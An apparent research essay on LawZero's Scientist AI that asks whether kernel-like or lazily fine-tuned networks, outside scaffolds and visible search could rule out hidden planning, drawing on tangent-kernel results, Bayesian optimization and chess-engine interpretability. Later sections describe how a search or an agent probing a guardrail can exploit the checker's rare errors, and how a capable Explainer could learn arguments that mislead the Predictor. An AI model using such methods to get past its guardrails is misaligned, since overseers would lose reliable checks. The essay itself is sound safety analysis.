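TabPFN's second version also limits the number of rows, columns and possible outputs, so Beaglehole and colleagues could not run it on every dataset. But it needs no tuning, while the other methods need about 100 times as much computation when they are tuned. TabDPT, another pretrained network for tables, had a lower average error than xRFM on a smaller set of numerical tasks.

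A prior-fitted network would predict by similarity if its synthetic data came from a single Gaussian process, because the posterior average is then exactly a kernel regression. With a more varied prior, it cannot use fixed weights and still match the posterior. Suppose a table lists patients' ages and blood pressures. A new prediction should give the most weight to patients of a similar age if the known outcomes follow age, or to patients with similar blood pressure if they follow blood pressure. A good network would have to infer which of the two matters from those outcomes.

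The transformers studied by von Oswald's team and by Turnbull and Simon made predictions close to a fixed weighted sum of the answers, but their tasks involved only linear rules, so the results are weak evidence about TabPFN. Researchers could test TabPFN more directly by changing one patient's outcome and recording how the prediction for another patient changes. With a fixed kernel and squared error, that change would be the same whatever the other outcomes were.

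### Starting from a language model

A kernel for the Predictor would need a way to represent statements as numbers, and a pretrained language model can provide one. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) froze Llama-3.1-8B and trained recursive feature machines on its activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes a text. On a test of detecting made-up answers to questions, this method reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same language model when asked directly for a judgment.

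However, linear regression on the same activations reached 92.9%. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from the frozen network, and the kernel added about one percentage point.

Developers can also keep training the language model, but so gently that its tangent kernel hardly changes. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested when this happens with RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller model. They turned 14 tasks into filling a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". Regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On eight of them, fine-tuning itself consistently behaved like training with a fixed kernel. These are some of the accuracies with 64 training examples per class:

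| Task | Fine-tuning | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Is a sentence subjective? | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| What is a news story about? | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| What type of question is this? | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |

Malladi and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. Fine-tuning a very wide model acts like kernel regression if the model can almost do the task already, since it then needs to change very little. They suspect the failures came from poor prompts. The prompt for classifying question types was only a colon, and the prompts for sentence pairs made some of them ungrammatical.

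Better prompts might therefore help, but the failures are still discouraging for Scientist AI because judging whether one statement supports or contradicts another is close to the Predictor's job. The syntax that separates facts from claims would also be unfamiliar to a pretrained model, so the model would probably need to change more.

Larger models give similar results on familiar tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by training small matrices added to the frozen weights. The tangent kernel grew or shrank, but the cosine between its tables of similarities before and during training stayed above 0.99, so the pattern of similarities hardly changed. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports another check of laziness on Llama-3-8B.

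Even at a cosine of 0.99, the kernel can have a new component 14% as large as the kernel itself. A guardrail may depend on the similarity between two queries that differ in one clause, and that single entry in the kernel matrix could change a lot with little effect on the cosine.

Developers can force fine-tuning to stay closer to the original kernel. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of strength λ for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values. Their bound on how far the parameters can move after training time t is proportional to

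(1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. At t = 100, a penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces this factor from 100 to 10, and further training barely raises it. Too strong a penalty keeps the model from changing enough to learn the new task well.

### Where a search could still hide

Almost all of the argument against hidden search still applies to a recursive feature machine. With 1,000 input coordinates, M contains 500,500 independent numbers, but they only stretch and rotate the inputs before a fixed formula compares them. No step generates options or chooses among them. However, the data can now change which cases count as similar, so the machine can still learn a bad measure, such as one based on the star.

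M alone is probably too weak for statements in words and symbols, because it can give some coordinates more weight but can't build a concept such as negation from them.

A frozen language model can supply such concepts, but any planner in it would still shape the similarities. The model might rate two questions as similar because the planner would benefit from the same answer to both. The developers could instead train the first stage on Scientist AI's own data. This would remove some likely sources of goals, but the first stage would then need the same safety argument as an ordinary Predictor. The factor C_bad in the safety theorem covers all of training, so it would include the stage in which features change freely.

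TabPFN has even less protection of this kind, because all of its layers learn features and no kernel regression follows them. A table of numbers contains little information that a search could use to influence the world, whereas the Predictor would read statements about people, plans and its own guardrail.

Freezing the measure does make the last stage easier to audit. If the estimated log-odds of harm are 1.2, developers could find that one past case contributed 0.9, another 0.6 and a third −0.3. If the case that contributed 0.9 is irrelevant to the question, they have found a fault in the similarity measure. With millions of examples, the contributions may be too small and numerous to read one by one, but developers could still add them up by source or topic.

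Once the similarity measure is frozen, the training examples can explain the whole answer if a kernel regression on the frozen activations produces it. In lazy fine-tuning, they explain only the correction to the pretrained model's answer. If the pretrained model starts at −3 and fine-tuning adds 1, the fine-tuning examples explain the 1 but not the −3, which comes from pretraining.

Developers can also test the similarity measure directly. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* suggests checking whether a kernel rates a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in the grass. For the Predictor, developers could run the same kind of check with the paraphrases and translations that Bengio and colleagues propose.

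Such checks only cover the pairs that someone thinks of. Lin tried a broader approach on small networks that had to represent 50 known features with fewer hidden units. The eigenvalues of the trained network's tangent kernel dropped sharply after the 50th, and the kernel's strongest patterns matched the known features almost one to one. This required adjusting how much the less important features counted, and Lin knew in advance what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a large language model, and having one would not necessarily show whether the network searches over them.

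### Experiments on the frozen part

An informative experiment would vary how much of the network comes before the kernel. *Aggregate and conquer* already trains a separate detector on each layer of a language model. LawZero could similarly train a kernel on each layer to answer the Predictor's questions, and see how early in the network the answers become accurate. Search takes many steps of computation, so if the first few layers were enough for good answers, little search could be happening in them. If the kernel were accurate only on the last layers, freezing them would mostly move the problem from the kernel to the features, and researchers would have to look for search there directly.

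The comparison should also cover several dataset sizes. If the frozen measure gained little from more data, like the partly trained kernels of Vyas and colleagues, the developers would have to unfreeze it from time to time and recheck it after each update.

Finally, LawZero could add many records of people making the same false claim to the last stage's training data, without changing the frozen measure. If the claim's estimated probability rose, the measure would be wrongly treating people's statements as evidence that the claim is true. The developers could trace the increase to the individual records.

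## Could the search be placed outside the network?

A network with a frozen, learned similarity measure still has to produce the whole answer. Another compromise is to have the network only score hypotheses, while a separate generator proposes them and ordinary code decides which ones to pursue. The scorer might then not need to search, so a kernel-like network might be good enough. Scientist AI already divides the work in roughly this way, although its design doesn't require a kernel-like scorer.

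For small problems, visible code can do the searching that a fixed kernel cannot do. To find five relevant bits out of 100, for example, a short program could list every candidate rule and delete those that contradict the data, so it would need far fewer examples than a kernel. But no program can list every possible explanation of a disease, so Scientist AI needs a learned component to propose the promising ones.

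### How the parts would answer one question

Suppose a researcher asks whether a new compound lowers blood pressure. The scaffold turns the question into a true-or-false statement and sends it to the Predictor with the relevant context. The inference network could answer in one pass. For a more careful answer, the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as "the compound blocks a certain enzyme" and "the compound survives digestion". It can also propose how the statements depend on each other.

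The Explainer doesn't decide whether its statements are true. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the system draws truth values for them from the Predictor's probabilities, asks the Predictor the original question under each combination, and averages the answers. With only two statements, the average is easy to calculate exactly. Say the Predictor gives a 30% probability that both are true, a 90% chance of lower blood pressure if they are, and a 10% chance otherwise:

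0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Another set of statements, perhaps about the kidneys, might lead to 0.40. The system would then return the average, 0.37, with the statements as an explanation, if the guardrail allows it.

An exact Bayesian posterior would give the same total whichever statements the sum runs over. The answers 0.34 and 0.40 differ only because the Predictor's probabilities are not fully consistent. The less consistent they are, the more influence the Explainer has. Suppose the Predictor directly estimates the risk of liver damage at 2%, but would estimate 11% if it considered a particular mechanism. An Explainer that never proposed this mechanism would keep the estimate low.

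The scaffold sometimes also has to choose between answers, because a forecast can affect what it forecasts. If the system announced a 5% risk of a bank run, the risk might stay at 5%, but if it announced 90%, the resulting panic might raise the risk to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once released. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose between them by a rule that people can inspect. If the network made this choice itself, it would be choosing between futures, which the design tries to prevent.

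### Letting a kernel choose experiments

Bayesian optimization has long combined a kernel-based scorer with a visible search. It is used to find good settings for something that is expensive to test, such as the recipe for a chemical reaction. For each possible experiment, a Gaussian process gives a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ for that prediction. Ordinary code turns the two numbers into a score, runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to the data, and repeats.

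One common score is the upper confidence bound, μ + βσ, where β sets how much the search values uncertainty. Another is the expected improvement over the best result so far, y*:

expected improvement = (μ − y*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

Suppose the best recipe so far has a yield of 70%. The Gaussian process predicts that a slight variation will yield 72%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that an unfamiliar recipe will yield 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for the variation and 3.8 for the unfamiliar recipe. The code therefore tries the unfamiliar recipe, even though it will probably be worse than the current best. An upper confidence bound with β = 2 leads to the same choice, but β = 0.5 leads to the slight variation.

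The list of candidates and the rule for choosing among them are both in the code, so the scorer contains no hidden search. A search of this kind is enough for some discoveries. In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that used a Bayesian search to choose which catalyst mixtures to make and test. It found mixtures much more active than the ones it started with.

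AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a much stronger proposer. Its language models suggest changes to a computer program, automatic tests run and score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Among other results, it found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with fewer multiplications than applying Strassen's method repeatedly.

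Both systems can tolerate bad guesses because something other than a neural network checks them. A wrong prediction leads the robot to run one failed experiment, and the result then improves the predictions for similar recipes. In Scientist AI, the Predictor often has to do the checking itself. For example, it has to judge whether an action would cause harm, because nobody can try the action first to find out.

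### Chess with and without search

In chess, researchers can directly test how much an outside search adds by running the same network with and without one. The engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) has a policy network that assigns probabilities to moves and a value network that predicts who will win. A separate search program uses the policy network to choose which continuations to explore and the value network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

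Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search helps in a tournament between chess engines. Without search, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 and its value network 2418. With 400 search simulations per move, Leela's rating rose to 2858. At 440 points above the value network, the searching version should score about 93% against it. AlphaZero, an older engine, gained a similar amount, from 1992 to 2470. Search can therefore make a fairly weak scorer much stronger.

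Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how well a network could play without such a search. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost none of which started from a position in the training data. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

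Some search remained even here. Producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computation. During a game, simple code also listed every legal move, had the network score each one, and played the move with the highest score. This is close to the proposed division of labor between a scorer and a scaffold. Most of the search had moved into preparing the training data, much as amortized inference moves the work of answering questions into training.

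The network still fell short of Stockfish, and it had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves scored near 100%, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having the code consult Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99%.

### Look-ahead inside the chess network

Strong play in one pass doesn't show whether a network searches internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether Leela's policy network does, using puzzles that a smaller network got wrong. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, ran the network on the altered board, and copied its activations for one square into its run on the original board.

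The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer typically reduced the correct move's probability by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from the activations, predicted that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

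A search must consider several options and choose among them, so looking ahead along one line of play is not enough. Jenner and colleagues did not test for this. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used puzzles with two promising lines of play and found that disrupting the network's information about one line often made it choose the other. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer version of Leela in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* and found that the computations supporting different candidate moves run largely in parallel. These findings make some form of hidden search plausible, although no one has identified a complete procedure that generates and compares lines of play.

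These findings count against the idea that visible search makes hidden search unnecessary. Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though it runs inside a search program, probably because it is trained to match the results of that search, and doing part of the search internally helps. The Predictor could face similar pressure, because it is trained to match the result of a huge sum over theories. Moving the search into the scaffold would leave the network less to do when it answers a question, but training would still reward better answers, however the network computed them.

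Lazy training could block this route because it could not build the components that look-ahead needs. None of these studies tested how well a kernel-like network plays chess, with or without a search outside the network.

Finding an algorithm inside a network also doesn't show what the network will answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela's policy network solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but later layers replaced the winning move with a safer-looking one. Adjusting the activations to weaken this bias toward safe play led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. A Predictor could likewise compute the right answer internally and output a wrong one without having any goal.

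An outside check could catch many such errors. In 97% of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Miłosz and colleagues found that a stronger network had ranked the solution second in 71% of its failures. Code that used a reliable checker to compare the network's top two moves could therefore correct most of those failures.

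Explicit search also works better on unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on a version of Ruoss's data that left out boards with unusual numbers of pieces. It chose Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time on ordinary boards but only 2.0% on boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% of its moves were still legal. It did almost as well as usual on puzzles with an extra queen or similar oddities, so it had learned more than a list of familiar positions. But engines with explicit search adapted better when the researchers shuffled the starting positions.

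A chess program can search unfamiliar boards because the rules specify exactly what each move does. For most scientific questions, the scaffold has no such rules. It would have to use the Predictor to estimate the result of each step, so the Predictor's errors would affect both the course of the search and the final scores.

### Searching for the scorer's mistakes

The more candidates a search considers, the more likely the winner's score is due to an error. Suppose all the candidates are equally worthless and the scorer's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates will look about 1.5 points better than it is, the highest of 1,000 about 3.2 points, and the highest of a million about 4.9.

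With a smooth kernel, similar candidates share most of their errors, so a million slight variations on one idea offer few new chances to find a scoring error. But if the scorer overrates a whole region, a search for higher scores will move into it, and the scores of nearby candidates won't reveal the error.

Mistakes are also larger where there is little data. Suppose 500 candidates are familiar, with errors of about 0.2, and 500 are unfamiliar, with errors of about 1. If all of them are worthless, the best-scoring unfamiliar candidate will look about 3 points better than it is, and the best-scoring familiar one only 0.6 points better. Subtracting three standard deviations of its error from each candidate's score removes almost all of this advantage. But an unfamiliar candidate that really is 2 points better than the rest will then score about −1 on average, so the search will usually pass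 it over.

Bayesian optimization instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. That is reasonable when the next step is a harmless experiment that will reveal the truth, but a guardrail has to treat uncertainty as a reason to refuse. In the example with the two recipes, μ − 2σ is 68% for the slight variation and 35% for the unfamiliar recipe, so the ranking reverses. A scaffold could use the bonus to decide which hypotheses to study and the penalty to decide which actions to allow. Both would depend on the kernel's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be badly wrong, as with Jupiter's moon Io.

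Like an agent probing a guardrail, a search can turn rare errors into common ones. Suppose the Predictor seriously underestimates the risk of one proposed action in 10,000. If the scaffold takes only the 1 in 1,000 actions that seem safest, and all the underestimated ones are in that group, one in 10 of the actions it takes is a serious mistake.

Bengio proposes training an agent and its guardrail together to keep the agent away from such errors. The scaffold could also search fewer candidates, since a search over 10 exploits errors much less than a search over a million. Developers can set that limit directly when the search is visible.

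### Who proposes the hypotheses?

The Explainer is itself a learned network, which again raises the question of whether it should be kernel-like. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design, that the Explainer can be held to a lower safety standard than the Predictor. They call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator, and accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. They model this arrangement on proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful prover without trusting it.

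A kernel-like Explainer would probably be safe but unimaginative. It could combine pieces of known explanations, but each piece would have to be likely given similar cases in the data. If a correct explanation has five steps, an Explainer that gets each step right half the time needs 32 attempts on average to propose the whole explanation, while one that gets each step right a tenth of the time needs 100,000.

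More attempts also require a more accurate Predictor. If the Predictor wrongly accepts one bad explanation in 1,000, the stronger Explainer produces about 3 false discoveries for every 100 true ones, while the weaker Explainer produces about 100 false discoveries for every true one. A weak Explainer therefore works well with an exact checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, but poorly with a kernel-like Predictor that is unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

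A checker can approve only explanations that the Explainer proposes. Similarly, in chess experiments by Miłosz and colleagues, additional training recovered winning moves that the original network had ranked second or third, but none that it had given a probability below about 5%.

An Explainer that learns features could propose better hypotheses, but it might then do the hidden search itself. It might choose hypotheses for how the Predictor or a human reader would respond to them, rather than for how well they explain the data. The comparison with proof systems offers only limited reassurance, because a proof system's verifier rejects false proofs with high probability, whoever wrote them, and the Predictor has no such guarantee for every argument it might receive. A capable Explainer could learn which arguments mislead the Predictor.

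Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem partly accounts for this. It treats the average over the Explainer's hypotheses as part of the Predictor's answer, so an Explainer that caused coordinated errors in those averages could make the Predictor count as dangerous. A kernel-like inference network would therefore not be enough to establish the theorem's bound. Researchers would have to estimate how often dangerous combinations of the network and the Explainer arise, including combinations in which the Explainer learned features freely.

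Developers could limit the Explainer's influence by running several independently trained Explainers and having the guardrail use the highest of the resulting risk estimates. An Explainer that left out a harmful mechanism would then not lower the estimate if another Explainer proposed that mechanism. But the guardrail would block more harmless actions, because a single far-fetched hypothesis could raise the estimate.

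### An agent built from a predictor

The complete system can pursue a goal even if none of its learned parts does. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. A few lines of code could run this query for every available action and carry out the one most likely to do both. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

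Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. In this example, the Predictor supplies the intelligence, and the code supplies the goal and the affordances. With a kernel-like Predictor, the combined system would still be an agent, but a less capable one.

Visible search lets people read the goal, record every option the code considered and stop the process at any point, but they still can't foresee what it will choose. Anyone can read Stockfish's code, yet its moves surprise expert players. If a research system could order chemicals or send emails, its developers might understand the selection rule perfectly and still be unprepared for the plan that scores highest.

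Users' questions can also bring planning back into the network. If a user asks the Predictor what an expert chemist would do next, the network has to predict the result of the chemist's planning to answer well. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about agents' behavior, partly to prevent misuse. That restriction would remove some of the need for planning inside the network. A guardrail for AI agents could not adopt it fully, because it has to predict what those agents and the people they deal with will do next.
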